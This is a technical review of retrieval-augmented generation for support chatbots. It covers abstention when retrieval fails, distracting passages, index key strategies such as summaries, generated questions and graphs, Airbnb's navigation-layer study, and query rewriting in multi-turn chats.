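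The model can also combine its memory with the passages. In one question from Joren and colleagues, it had to name the role that an actress from a certain film had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passages listed the film's actresses, and the model had to supply the role from memory. This approach can produce badly wrong answers when the missing fact isn't common knowledge. Leung and colleagues' model was asked for a company's total liabilities, which the documents didn't contain. It calculated a figure from acquisition, financing and investment amounts and presented that as the answer.

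The model can also base its answer on a misleading passage. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested how readily three small models do this. Each question came with five passages. In one version, none of them contained the answer. In another, Setiawan had edited one passage so that it fluently supported a wrong answer, for example by replacing a singer's name. Setiawan instructed the models to abstain if the passages weren't enough. They answered at most 3% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when one passage was misleading. Of the answers given with a misleading passage, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made little difference.

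An outdated policy page probably affects a model much as Setiawan's edited passages do, because it is also relevant, well written and wrong. An instruction to abstain when information is missing doesn't cover this case, because nothing appears to be missing.

A fourth response is to deny that the thing in the question exists. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about items added to the game Minecraft after the date of the documents. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. One model correctly replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. Another said that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would provide 0 points, when it actually provides 4. A company's chatbot could make the same mistake when a customer asks about a product launched last week.

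### Does retrieval make models more or less willing to abstain?

Joren and colleagues gave researchers a way to separate bad retrieval from a model's bad use of good passages. They define a set of passages as sufficient for a question if it supports a plausible answer. A passage can be highly relevant and still insufficient. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the web's "page not found" error its number. A passage explaining the error is relevant but doesn't name the laboratory. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a passage stating an outdated refund rule would count as sufficient for a question about refunds.

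The researchers labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reproduced 93% of the labels. This let them sort much larger datasets automatically. On the hand-labelled set, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered wrongly in 14.3% of cases when the passages were sufficient and 40.4% when they were insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 3.2% and 36.5% of cases. When the passages were insufficient, the five models tested abstained in 50% to 73% of cases.

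Rashtchian and Juan's most surprising result was that models abstained less once they had passages to read. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%. The smaller Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no passages, and to 66.1% when it had passages that didn't contain enough information to answer. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that any extra text makes a model more confident. This may be true, but the comparisons exaggerate the effect. Much of the fall in abstention is welcome, because the passages supplied the answers to many questions. The 66.1% covers only questions for which retrieval had failed, and those may be harder than average.

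Thakur and colleagues' test, from October 2026, avoids this problem by measuring abstention only on questions that can't be answered from the documents or, as far as possible, from the model's memory. It has 300 of these questions and 700 answerable ones. Across 27 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, models correctly abstained on average 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% with one search. Joren and colleagues' result would suggest the opposite. When a question has no answer, reading related passages seems to help a model detect that information is missing.

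Letting the models search up to two more times lowered correct abstention to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. After one search, one model correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but when it searched again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. This is the similar-product error, and more searching gave it more chances to occur. Companies that let an agent search repeatedly should test it on questions with no answer as well as on hard ones.

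Larger models answered more accurately in this test, but neither size nor release date was significantly linked to correct abstention, so a newer model may not solve the problem. Twenty of the 27 models were open-weight, which makes the test a weaker guide to the best commercial systems. The instructions also didn't mention that the game might contain items newer than the documents, and saying so might have prevented some of the denials.

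Abstention rates vary widely across other tests from 2026. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions. The most cautious model, Phi-4, also refused 18.3% of the questions it could have answered. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) reports that two models recognized more than 99% of unanswerable questions and a third recognized 94%. The passages in that test were plainly irrelevant, while Chen and colleagues used many near misses, such as sets in which a related passage replaced one of the needed ones. Near misses don't fully explain the difference, because Setiawan's small models almost always abstained when given high-ranking passages that lacked the answer. Setiawan required the models to enter "answer" or "abstain" in a separate field, which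 may have helped.

In commercial products, the vendor's settings may matter as much as the model. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) report in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* that in 54 trials with weak retrieval, a Gemini product answered 53 times, an OpenAI product 12 times and CustomGPT.ai 9 times. They attribute the gap to the products' policies on when to decline. Do Rosario founded CustomGPT.ai, so the ranking needs independent confirmation, but the size of the gap suggests that buyers should test how products respond to weak retrieval before choosing one.

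### Passages that distract

Recall and MRR measure how well a system finds the right passage, but not how the other retrieved passages affect the answer. That suits people, who can skip useless search results, but a model processes everything in its prompt. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the irrelevant passages were of a kind that makes models more likely to answer. For the largest model, Llama 70B, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 83.5%. Recall and MRR would be the same in both cases if the relevant passage had the same rank.

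To measure this, the researchers give the model one passage p at a time with the question q, and record the probability that it declines to answer. The passage's utility is

u(q, p) = R × (1 − P(declines | q, p))

where R is 1 if the passage contains the needed information and −1 if it doesn't. A relevant passage that the model readily uses scores close to 1. An irrelevant one scores close to −1 if it usually tempts the model into answering, and close to 0 if the model sees that it is useless. The score for a whole set of k passages, called UDCG, is

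UDCG = σ( (1/k) × Σ u⁺ + (γ/k) × Σ u⁻ )

Σ u⁺ is the sum of the positive utilities and Σ u⁻ the sum of the negative ones. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and γ sets how much distraction counts. The researchers set γ to 1/3.

Suppose the airline's bereavement passage has a utility of 0.9 and comes with four passages about pets and baggage, each with a utility of −0.1. The sum inside the brackets is 0.9/5 − (1/3) × 0.4/5 = 0.153, and UDCG is 0.54. If the other four are about refunds and cancellations, each with a utility of −0.9, the sum is 0.9/5 − (1/3) × 3.6/5 = −0.06, and UDCG falls to 0.485.

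The researchers then selected five of 25 passages for each question in two ways. Both put relevant passages first, but one filled the remaining places with the highest-ranked irrelevant passages and the other with the least distracting ones. The second method cut Llama 70B's wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0% and the smaller Gemma 4B's from 18.2% to 10.9%. Correct answers rose by less than two percentage points. Wrong answers fell mostly on questions with no relevant passage, where the models abstained instead of answering.

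UDCG also predicts answer quality better than the older measures. The paper reports an improvement of up to 36%. Averaged over its six models and five datasets, the correlation with answer quality is 0.64 for UDCG and 0.54 for MRR, a smaller gain of about 18%. The correlation is 0.58 for a simpler measure, the share of retrieved passages that are relevant.

The method needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also needs a person or another model to judge which passages are relevant. The researchers gave this judge the correct answer to each question, which is possible in a test but not in a live conversation. A company could still use the scores to find pages that regularly lead its chatbot to wrong answers. If the reference answers are current, an outdated page should rank among the worst.

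### Where the wrong answers come from

A simple calculation shows how much of the damage comes from missed passages. If the search finds the needed passage for a share h of N questions, then

wrong answers = N × [ h × e + (1 − h) × (1 − a) × m ]

where e is the error rate with the passage, a is the share of misses on which the model abstains, and m is the error rate when it answers without the passage.

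Suppose the search succeeds for 900 of 1,000 questions, and the model answers 5% of those, or 45, incorrectly. It answers the other 100 anyway and gets 80 wrong. Failed searches then account for 80 of the 125 wrong answers, or 64%, although they occur on only 10% of the questions. The table compares this case with some alternatives, with counts rounded to whole answers.

| Case | Correct | No answer | Wrong | Share of wrong answers due to misses |
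|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers everything | 875 | 0 | 125 | 64% |
| It abstains on half of the misses | 865 | 50 | 85 | 47% |
| It also abstains on 6% of the other questions | 814 | 104 | 82 | 49% |
| It answers everything, but the search misses only 50 | 912 | 0 | 88 | 46% |

Abstaining on half of the misses removes about a third of the wrong answers and only 10 correct ones, which were mostly luck. In the third case, needless abstention removes 51 more correct answers and only 3 more wrong ones. Halving the number of misses prevents almost as many wrong answers as abstaining on half of them, and the chatbot still answers the customers' questions.

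Some of these assumptions are close to measured values. Thakur and colleagues' search found the target passage for 91% of answerable questions. With insufficient passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained half the time and was wrong in 40% of cases, like the model in the second row. The assumed 5% rate of misreading good passages is less certain. If the model misread them as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro did, in 14.3% of cases, it would give 129 wrong answers from good passages, and the share of wrong answers due to misses would drop from 64% to 38%. The assumed 80% rate of wrong answers after a miss can also be far too high for a cautious system. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), an agent using hybrid search refused 76.7% of questions after the researchers removed the needed passages, and answered 12.8% wrongly.

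von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, made the same kind of breakdown with real data. On Google queries, embedding search found the needed paragraph only 35% of the time. Two small models, Apertus 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, both answered about 24% of the questions correctly, so a test of accuracy alone would rate them equal. But Apertus hardly ever abstained and gave wrong answers to 73% of the questions, while Qwen abstained on 36% and got 40% wrong. The published rates imply that misses caused 72% of Apertus's wrong answers and 59% of Qwen's. The absolute error rates are probably too high, because the test required an exact match with a reference answer and so counted some correct answers in other words as wrong.

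None of these breakdowns counts outdated passages separately. If 20 of the 900 passages found in the example were out of date, a model that reported them faithfully would give about 20 more wrong answers. The search would still appear to have succeeded on all 900 questions, so abstaining on misses would prevent none of the extra errors.

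## What to store in the index: how strategies are compared

Each entry in a knowledge index has a key, which the search compares with the customer's question, and a text, which the system gives to the model. In the simplest design, one passage serves as both. But an airline could also use a one-line summary of each policy as the key and give the model the full policy whose summary matches.

A poor key makes the search miss the right policy, while faulty text goes into the model's answer, and the chatbot may even cite it. The difference matters most when a language model writes part of the index, because it can leave things out or get them wrong. An error in a generated summary used only as a key can make the airline's chatbot miss a match, but if the chatbot answers from the summary, a customer can lose money.

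### One refund policy, eight index entries

Suppose the airline has a page called "Refunds for unused tickets":

- Refundable tickets: Passengers can claim back the full fare until departure.
- Non-refundable tickets: The airline keeps the fare. It refunds the airport taxes if the passenger claims them within 12 months.
- How to claim: Send form RF-2. Customers of a travel agency must claim from the agency.

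A separate page on fare types states that Saver tickets are non-refundable. A customer writes, "I missed my flight. Do I get anything back on my Saver ticket?" The correct answer is that the customer can reclaim the airport taxes for 12 months. The table shows what each strategy could store to help the search find this answer.

| Strategy | Key that the search compares | Text that the model receives |
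|---|---|---|
| Plain passage | The paragraph on non-refundable tickets | The same paragraph |
| Passage with added context | "From the policy on tickets that passengers did not use:" plus the paragraph | The paragraph, with or without the added line |
| Title | "Refunds for unused tickets" | The whole page |
| Summary | "What passengers get back for a flight they did not take, and how to claim it" | The whole page, or only a summary |
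| Generated question | "What can I get back if I miss a flight on a non-refundable ticket?" | The paragraph |
| Question-answer pair | The same question | "The airport taxes, if you claim within 12 months." |
| Bridging fact | "Passengers can claim back the airport taxes on an unused Saver ticket." | The same sentence |
| Graph | Saver ticket → non-refundable ticket → airport taxes | The facts or passages along the path |

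For plain passages, software splits the page and computes each key from the passage's own text. The passage size is hard to choose. A vector for the whole page represents fares, taxes, forms and travel agencies at once, so it may not closely match a question about any one of them. A single sentence can match closely, but "The airline keeps the fare" is misleading without its heading and the sentence after it.

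A system can avoid part of this trade-off by searching small passages and then giving the model the larger document around each match. *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that does this with the British National Health Service's web pages on health conditions. Fetching the whole page keeps rules and exceptions together but uses a lot of text. Training examples with five full pages each averaged 74,641 tokens, compared with 7,544 for examples that used summaries.

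Adding context helps with passages that are hard to understand on their own. A language model writes a short explanation of where each passage belongs, and software puts it in front of the passage before computing the key. For example, the explanation could name the Philippines in the passage about typhoons that called it only "the country".

Indexing titles requires no generated text. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation for Domain-specific Question Answering* (2024), Sharma, Yoon and colleagues describe a support system for Adobe's software that represents each help page by its title and a description of 20 to 50 words. They considered this enough because each page covers one specific task. This approach would work less well for the airline's refund page, whose title mentions neither taxes nor form RF-2.

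A summary covers more of a page than its title does. A language model writes one for each document when the airline builds the index, so customers don't have to wait while it is written. But if the model answers from the summary alone, it has no access to details the summary omits, and a deadline such as the 12 months is easy to omit.

A language model can generate questions by breaking each passage into single facts and writing questions that each fact answers. The search compares the customer's question with these, on the theory that a question resembles another question more than it resembles a policy. A question-answer pair also stores a ready answer. Adobe's index combines help pages and questions from its user forum with pairs that a model generated from help pages and video transcripts. When two pairs are nearly identical, the system can drop the one from the less credible source,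 ranking help pages highest and generated pairs lowest.

The last two strategies connect documents. For a graph index, a language model extracts entities and the relations between them, and the search follows these links from the entities named in the question. A bridging fact states such a connection as an ordinary sentence. In *IndexRAG*, Bao and Shi (2026) generate these sentences by finding names that occur in two to ten documents, collecting the facts about each name, and prompting a model to infer new facts from them in combination. In their example, one page names the director of the film *Aylwin* and another gives his birthplace. The generated sentence combines the two, so a question about where the film's director was born can match a single entry.

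The bridging fact about Saver tickets combines information from two of the airline's pages, so a chatbot that uses it should cite both. Someone also has to regenerate it when either page changes. Summaries, questions and answers written by a model also need regenerating when their sources change. An outdated summary used as a search key may only cause the search to miss a page, but an outdated stored answer can misinform customers even after the airline has corrected the policy.

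### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of two kinds of index should use the same documents, questions, search method and answering model for both. The number and length of the passages given to the model should also match. Five 300-word passages give the model more evidence than five 100-word passages, so the index with longer passages may score better for that reason alone. If an agent does the searching, it should be allowed the same number of searches with each index.

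The source of the questions matters too. Questions that a language model writes from a page tend to reuse the page's words, as SQuAD questions do, and to be limited to what the page covers.

Recall can also mislead when the index contains generated text. Bao and Shi tested this on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need facts from two to four documents. Adding bridging facts to the index lowered recall at 10 from 62.0% to 52.8% but raised the share of correct answers from 18.1% to 22.4%. Recall fell because the bridging facts displaced original passages from the top ten results, and recall counts only passages marked as relevant. A company that compares indexes should therefore check the answers as well as the ranking.

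### Where to split

Cutting documents at a fixed length is easy, but it often cuts answers in two. Dong, Goh and colleagues (2024) found in *Multi-view Content-aware Indexing for Long Document Retrieval* that 100-token passages truncated more than 70% of the longer answers in their data, and 200-token passages truncated 45%.

They then compared ordinary fixed-length passages with passages that never cross a section boundary. The documents were long Wikipedia articles. A language model wrote 3,027 of the questions, and the other 586 were real Google queries. The table gives average recall over both question sets and eight search methods, with an average of one and a half passages per question.

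| Maximum passage length | Ignoring sections | Staying within sections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37.2% | 41.6% |
| 200 tokens | 44.8% | 50.8% |
| 300 tokens | 48.1% | 53.9% |

The rows don't show which length is best, because 300-token passages give the model up to three times as much text as 100-token ones. Within each row, the length limit and the number of passages are the same, so the gain of four to six percentage points probably comes from keeping passages within sections. Whole sections, which averaged 375 to 510 tokens, reached 52.1%, about the same as 300-token passages within sections. The drop in splitting errors that Leung and colleagues reported fits this result, although they changed several things at once.

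Wikipedia articles have clear headings, as most help centres and clinical guidelines do. The method is less useful for text without sections, such as a chat transcript or a scanned letter.

### Summaries and titles as keys

Dong and colleagues also tested different keys for the same text. The model always received whole sections, and only the key changed. Average recall was 52.1% with the section's own text as the key, 46.7% with a list of keywords and 54.3% with a summary.

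Part of the summary's small advantage arises because embedding models can process only a limited amount of text. They cut off the end of a long section, while a summary fits. BM25 has no such limit, and with it, summaries raised recall from 66.7% to 72.2% on the model-written questions but lowered it from 19.6% to 17.6% on the Google queries.

Using all three keys together gave a recall of 68.7%, far higher than with any single key. The system took the top section from each search and removed duplicates, which left about one and a half sections on average. The model received one section when all three searches returned the same one, and two or three otherwise, so it got more text on the questions where the right section was least certain. The gain therefore reflects both better keys and better use of the same average amount of text.

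For the health service prototype, Chan and colleagues indexed 989 pages on health conditions in two ways, as 5,824 passages cut from the full pages and as 989 summaries 85% shorter than the originals. GPT-4o wrote 1,000 messages from imaginary patients, some of whom played down their symptoms or added unrelated complaints. The researchers measured how often the correct condition was among the first k results.

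| Index | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from full pages | 47% | 68% | 78% | 87% | 94% |
| Summaries | 51% | 76% | 83% | 93% | 98% |

Summaries lead by eight points at k = 5, but the comparison favors them because five summaries always cover five conditions, whereas five passages may all come from one or two pages. At k = 1, where each index returns exactly one condition, the lead is only four points, which could partly be chance. A fairer test would have continued down the list of passages until it reached five different pages.

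The researchers also tailored the summaries to these questions. They knew patients would describe symptoms and ask what to do, so they had the model keep that information. They advise that full pages may be better for a general search. For example, a patient who asks whether she can drink alcohol during a treatment needs a detail that a summary written for recognizing conditions might well omit.

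Titles do well in some collections and badly in others. In *RAG without Forgetting*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested titles, abstracts, keywords and full text as keys on 13 datasets with seven embedding models. Titles did best on six of the seven datasets from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Abstracts did best on programming questions from Stack Overflow, a medical collection and mathematical theorems. Keywords did best on coding puzzles and competition mathematics, and full text did best on scientific papers and the manual of a programming language.

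Titles may help a company less than these results suggest. The paper gives their advantage over full text on the forums as 10 to 20 points in one place and 15 to 40 in another. More seriously, it describes the documents as answers from the same forums as the test questions, and the titles as question titles. If each answer carries the title of the question it was written for, the search only had to match each question to its own title. The paper doesn't rule this out, and the ranking score of 0.97 out of 1 on the biology questions is suspiciously high for a benchmark built to be difficult. A company's search couldn't rely on such matches, because help centre articles aren't titled with each customer's own question.

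The differences between the other datasets are easier to believe. A title helps when it names the problem people ask about, so "How to remove highlights from a PDF" is a good key and "General conditions of carriage" is a poor one.

### Generated questions and stored answers

Raina and Gales (2024) ran the cleanest test of generated questions in *Question-Based Retrieval using Atomic Units for Enterprise RAG*. They kept the same set of passages and changed only the keys used to find them. The keys were the whole passage, its sentences, single facts that ChatGPT extracted from it, or up to 15 questions that ChatGPT wrote about each fact. They used 2,067 passages from Wikipedia with 10,570 test questions, and 375 passages from novels with 1,500 test questions. The novels stand in for a company's private documents, because a model is unlikely to know the answers already. The table shows how often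 the right passage ranked first.

| Key | Wikipedia, weaker embedding model | Wikipedia, stronger model | Novels, weaker model | Novels, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 65.5% | 76.2% | 33.7% | 42.1% |
| Each sentence | 70.2% | 80.1% | 42.6% | 47.7% |
| Each extracted fact | 72.6% | 80.0% | 43.9% | 49.7% |
| Questions about each fact | 76.3% | 80.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |

Smaller keys did better than whole passages in every comparison. Questions helped a lot on the novels, but on Wikipedia with the stronger embedding model they were no better than plain sentences, which don't have to be generated. Questions also help less when the model receives more passages. With five passages and the stronger embedding model, they raised recall on Wikipedia only from 94.4% to 94.5%, but on the novels they still raised it from 63.7% to 74.5%.

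For the Wikipedia set, storing 15 questions for each of 16,793 facts increases the index from 2,067 vectors to about 252,000. Raina and Gales found that removing near-duplicates could cut the number of questions by more than half without losing recall. The larger limitation is that every test question had its answer in exactly one passage. A customer's question that has no answer in the help centre could still closely match a generated question, and the test can't measure how often that would happen.

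Bao and Shi tested a related idea, with GPT-4o-mini answering 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They used a model to turn each document into question-answer pairs, but indexed only the answers, joined into one text per document. This text was both the search key and what GPT-4o-mini read. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference for this index and some linked indexes.

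| Index | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain passages of about 100 words | 50.2% | 42.2% | 19.0% |
| Extracted answers | 53.2% | 41.7% | 18.1% |
| Extracted answers and bridging facts | 53.9% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| FastGraphRAG (graph) | 50.0% | 49.5% | 17.5% |
| HippoRAG2 (graph) | 56.5% | 50.2% | 23.8% |

On HotpotQA, extracted answers beat plain passages by three points, and summaries fell in between at 51.7%. On the other two datasets, extracted answers did slightly worse than plain passages, so rewriting documents as answers did not reliably help. Rewriting can also lose details, a risk that generated keys don't have, because the model never receives the original wording. In the refund example, a careless rewrite could drop the rule that travel agency customers must claim from their agency.

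Hu and colleagues propose also using customers' questions to update the keys. When the system rewrites a question and the rewrite leads to a correct result, it adds the helpful parts of the rewrite to the key of the document it found. If many customers write "missed my flight", the refund page gradually becomes easier to find with those words. In their test, this raised BM25's average ranking score from 26.3 to 38.5 out of 100 and the scores of four embedding models by 11 to 15%.

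The idea suits customer service, where many people ask the same thing, but the evidence for it is puzzling. In five of the datasets, no two questions share a relevant document, so updating the index after one question can't directly help it find the document for another. BM25 still improved by 6 to 47% on these datasets. The researchers suggest that other documents' keys became more specialized and so competed less. A company would also need a reliable signal that an answer was correct, since otherwise the index could be updated based on wrong answers.

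### When links and graphs pay off

Linked indexes did better than plain passages on most of Bao and Shi's questions, which all need facts from more than one document. Bridging facts raised the share of correct answers by 0.7, 3.1 and 4.3 points over extracted answers alone. On MuSiQue, adding bridging facts to plain passages worked equally well, so a company could add them to its existing index.

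HippoRAG2 was the strongest single-search index overall, but it took 3.13 seconds to retrieve passages for a MuSiQue question, about ten times as long as the index with bridging facts. It also needs a second call to a language model for each question. FastGraphRAG's results varied by dataset. It beat plain passages by seven points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where many questions compare two people or films, but did slightly worse on the other two datasets.

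Most support questions probably need only one page. On a set of Google queries that also need only one page, bridging facts improved the score by just 0.1 points out of 100.

In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked more generally when such structures are worth building. They studied the memory of AI agents, which has to store chats and records of past actions, and also included a large Wikipedia collection. They compared graphs and generated notes with an agent that had no prepared structure and instead searched the raw text for words, read what it found, and searched again if necessary.

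Building a graph or a set of notes uses many tokens, but these are spread over every question that uses it. On records of agents' actions, with the tokens for building included, the lightest system used fewer tokens per question than the searching agent after about 2 questions about the same material, and HippoRAG2 did so after about 32. A busy help centre receives that many questions in a morning, so the tokens needed to build the index would rarely determine which strategy to choose.

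The researchers measured the share of questions whose answer was not contained in any single passage, chat message or step. In one set of long personal chats, the share was 61%, and the graphs and notes were on average 13 to 14 points more accurate than the searching agent. In the other three datasets, the share was between 9% and 18%, and the graphs and notes were 7 to 23 points less accurate. Four datasets are too few to set a threshold, and none of them contains support or medical documents. But a company can estimate this share from a sample of its own questions before it pays for a graph.

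A graph can also lose information. In the study, HippoRAG2, which stores relations between named things, dropped details such as the order of an agent's steps. In a sample of 60 questions about agents' actions, only 10% of the answers could be recovered from its graph, compared with 98% from a system that also kept the raw record. A graph of the refund policy could likewise record that the airline refunds taxes on non-refundable tickets but leave out the 12-month limit. Keeping the original policy alongside the graph avoids this, provided the model can open it.

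HippoRAG2 beat the searching agent by 3.1 points on Wikipedia questions that named both of the people or things they depended on, but the agent scored 11.3 points higher when a question named neither. Customers often describe a problem without naming the product or the policy, which favours the agent.

The two studies probably reached different results about graphs because they compared HippoRAG2 with different systems. On HotpotQA, it beat plain passages in one study and lost to an agent in the other. A graph helps a system that searches only once, but an agent that can search again may find the same connections without one. The choice of comparison also affects the results of the most detailed study of an index for customer support.

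### Airbnb's navigation layer

Bako, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills*, built a system that helps Airbnb's human support staff. For each case, an AI agent reads the reason for contact, the staff's notes and the conversation with the customer. It then writes step-by-step guidance for the employee and supports it with up to 15 quotations from Airbnb's internal articles.

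The agent searches the articles indirectly, through about 2,700 summary pages that work like an internal Wikipedia. GPT-4.1 wrote these pages by reading all 2,881 articles one at a time and, for each, either updating an existing page or creating a new one. Each page states which problem a procedure solves and which it doesn't, and links to the articles behind it. If several articles each describe part of a procedure, one page combines them. The researchers call these pages a navigation layer.

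The agent runs three to five hybrid searches over the summary pages, follows the links and reads the original articles. It may quote only from the articles, so an error in a summary page can keep the agent from finding the right article but can't be quoted as evidence. When another model checked all 3,168 links, about 4% were broken, irrelevant or poorly supported, and the researchers corrected them.

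A simple program looks for each quotation in the article that the agent cites, ignoring only differences in spacing and in the style of punctuation marks. If any quotation is missing from its article, the program rejects the whole output. All 1,769 quotations in the test passed, and 99.7% matched the source character for character. The researchers didn't record how many outputs the program had rejected along the way.

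The check prevents invented quotations without relying on a model's judgment, and any company could copy it. It can't detect irrelevant or outdated quotations, and it doesn't cover the guidance, which the agent writes in its own words.

The researchers tested the system on 132 real cases for which a support specialist had already approved some guidance. This may leave out the hardest cases, where nobody had found guidance worth approving. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-4.1 judged the results by majority vote over three attempts. The agent passed in 131 cases (99.2%) when the test was whether an employee could resolve the case with the guidance. It passed in 110 (83.3%) on the stricter test of whether the quotations alone were enough to reconstruct the approved guidance.

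The 99.2% is hard to interpret. According to the main text, the judge compared the agent's guidance with the approved version, but according to the appendix, which describes the judge's instructions, it received no approved version. If the appendix is right, the figure means only that GPT-4.1 judged the guidance correct. The measure also barely separates good systems from weaker ones, since Airbnb's existing search service reached 96.2% on it. The researchers consider the evidence measure more informative.

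The existing service scored 59.8% on that measure, 23.5 points lower. With 132 cases, a gap of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the navigation layer can't be credited with all of it, because the two systems also searched differently. The agent could detect missing evidence and search again, while the existing service followed a fixed script that finished searching before it began to write. The researchers also didn't match the number of searches or articles read, and they couldn't see how the service ranked its results or how current its index was.

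In a further test, the researchers gave the same agent the original articles to search, without any navigation layer, and it reached 78.0%, which is 18 points above the existing service. So most of the advantage seems to come from the agent and its search method, and the navigation layer adds about five points at most.

Even those five points are uncertain. The next table compares the full system with versions that each lack one part. "Lost" counts cases that only the full system passed, and "gained" counts cases that only the reduced version passed.

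| Version | Sufficient evidence | Lost | Gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.3% | | | |
| One summary page per article, no merging | 76.5% | 15 | 6 | 0.078 |
| Procedure text in place of problem descriptions | 78.8% | 14 | 8 | 0.286 |
| Links less precisely placed | 81.1% | 11 | 8 | 0.648 |
| No navigation layer | 78.0% | 14 | 7 | 0.189 |
| Keyword search only | 78.0% | 15 | 8 | 0.210 |
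| Embedding search only | 78.8% | 13 | 7 | 0.263 |

The p column comes from McNemar's test, which considers only the cases where two versions differ. Without merged pages, the agent lost 15 cases and gained 6. If merging made no difference, each of these 21 cases would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 7.8% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%, and none of the six versions meets that standard. One fairly low value is also more likely to occur by chance in six comparisons than in one.

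The navigation layer may still help. All six versions scored below the full system, and 132 cases are too few to reliably detect a difference of five or seven points. If the same proportions had held over twice as many cases, the value for merged pages would have fallen below 1%. The paper's discussion states that the way the layer is organized has an effect larger than noise, but the paper's own tests don't support this.

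The researchers also examined the 22 cases with insufficient evidence. Typically, the agent had found relevant articles, but the articles lacked an unwritten step that experienced employees know. The paper's invented example is using email if a file upload fails. The researchers reviewed these cases informally themselves, without independent reviewers. If they are right, Airbnb would gain more in these cases from writing better articles than from improving the index.

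The system takes about 90 seconds per case, while Airbnb's existing assistant takes 8 to 9. A 90-second wait is acceptable when an employee reviews the guidance before acting on it, but it would be too slow for most live chats.

### Which results carry over

Splitting documents along their own sections is the safest choice. It improved recall at every passage length Dong and colleagues tested, takes almost no extra work, and keeps more rules in the same passage as their exceptions. Search keys, such as sentences, summaries or questions, also tend to help when they are shorter or more focused than the text they lead to. The gains are largest when the embedding model is weak or the chatbot's language model receives only one passage, and they can nearly disappear with a strong embedding model and five passages.

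The best kind of key depends on the documents. Titles suit pages that each solve one clearly named problem. Generated questions helped much more with novels than with Wikipedia. Graphs and bridging facts are worth testing where many answers combine several pages, as with the Saver ticket, but they can do harm where few answers do. The only direct evidence here from customer service is Airbnb's, where how the agent searched mattered more than the navigation layer.

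A company starting out could index its pages by section, give the model the original text, and test one additional key at a time on a few hundred real questions. With only about a hundred questions, a five-point difference between two indexes may well be due to chance.

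## Retrieval in multi-turn conversations: what dialogue data show

Most tests of knowledge indexes use questions that make sense on their own, but in a chat, people leave out whatever the conversation has already made clear. Suppose the airline's chatbot has just explained that passengers can ask for a reduced bereavement fare, and the customer replies, "and if I already flew?" The answer is in the passage on bereavement fares, but the question contains almost nothing for a search to match. None of the help centre's passages contains "flew", and embedding search may well return the passage on cancelled flights.

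Other follow-ups refer back with a pronoun. A patient who has asked about ibuprofen might continue with "Can I take it while breastfeeding?", and a search for that sentence could return advice on any drug. If she then writes "What about paracetamol?", the search has to keep the term "breastfeeding" but replace "ibuprofen" with "paracetamol". If her next message is "How do I renew my prescription?", the earlier conversation is irrelevant. The system has to work out for every message which parts of the conversation still matter.

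### Adding the conversation to the query

The simplest remedy is to search with the whole conversation. This helps with the follow-up question "and if I already flew?", because the query then includes the word "bereavement" from an earlier message.

Searching with the whole conversation works badly when the topic changes. If the customer's next message is "Can my dog come too?", the useful word is "dog", which occurs in only one of the airline's five passages and so has a weight of 1.61 in keyword search. But "bereavement", "reduced" and "fare" are still in the query, and each has the same weight because it also occurs in only one passage. Counting only these four words, and ignoring repeats and passage length, the bereavement passage scores 3 × 1.61 = 4.83 and the pet passage 1.61. Searching with only the last message or two reduces this problem but can leave out the message that named the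 topic.

*Hi-Reco* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an animated assistant that answers questions about campus services and adds the conversation to the collection it searches. On ten follow-up questions, this raised a reranker's relevance score for the top result by 43%. That is weak evidence of better retrieval, because earlier messages on the same subject look relevant whether or not they contain the answer. If the chatbot has already given a wrong answer, it can also retrieve that answer and treat it as a source.

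### Rewriting the question

A language model can also rewrite the newest message as a complete question, such as "Can passengers get the bereavement fare after they have flown?" In the master's thesis *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Benchmark Datasets*, Alushi (2025) gives examples from a conversation about yoga. "Does it help in reducing stress?" becomes "Does Yoga help in reducing stress?", and "What are some of the main types?" gains the words "of Yoga". Alushi instructs the model to include only the essential context and add nothing that wasn't in the conversation.

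Rewriting the user's question requires an extra call to a model before the search can start, and a mistake in the rewrite affects both the search and the answer. If the model replaces "it" with the name of the wrong drug, the search may return a good passage about that drug, and the answer will look well supported.

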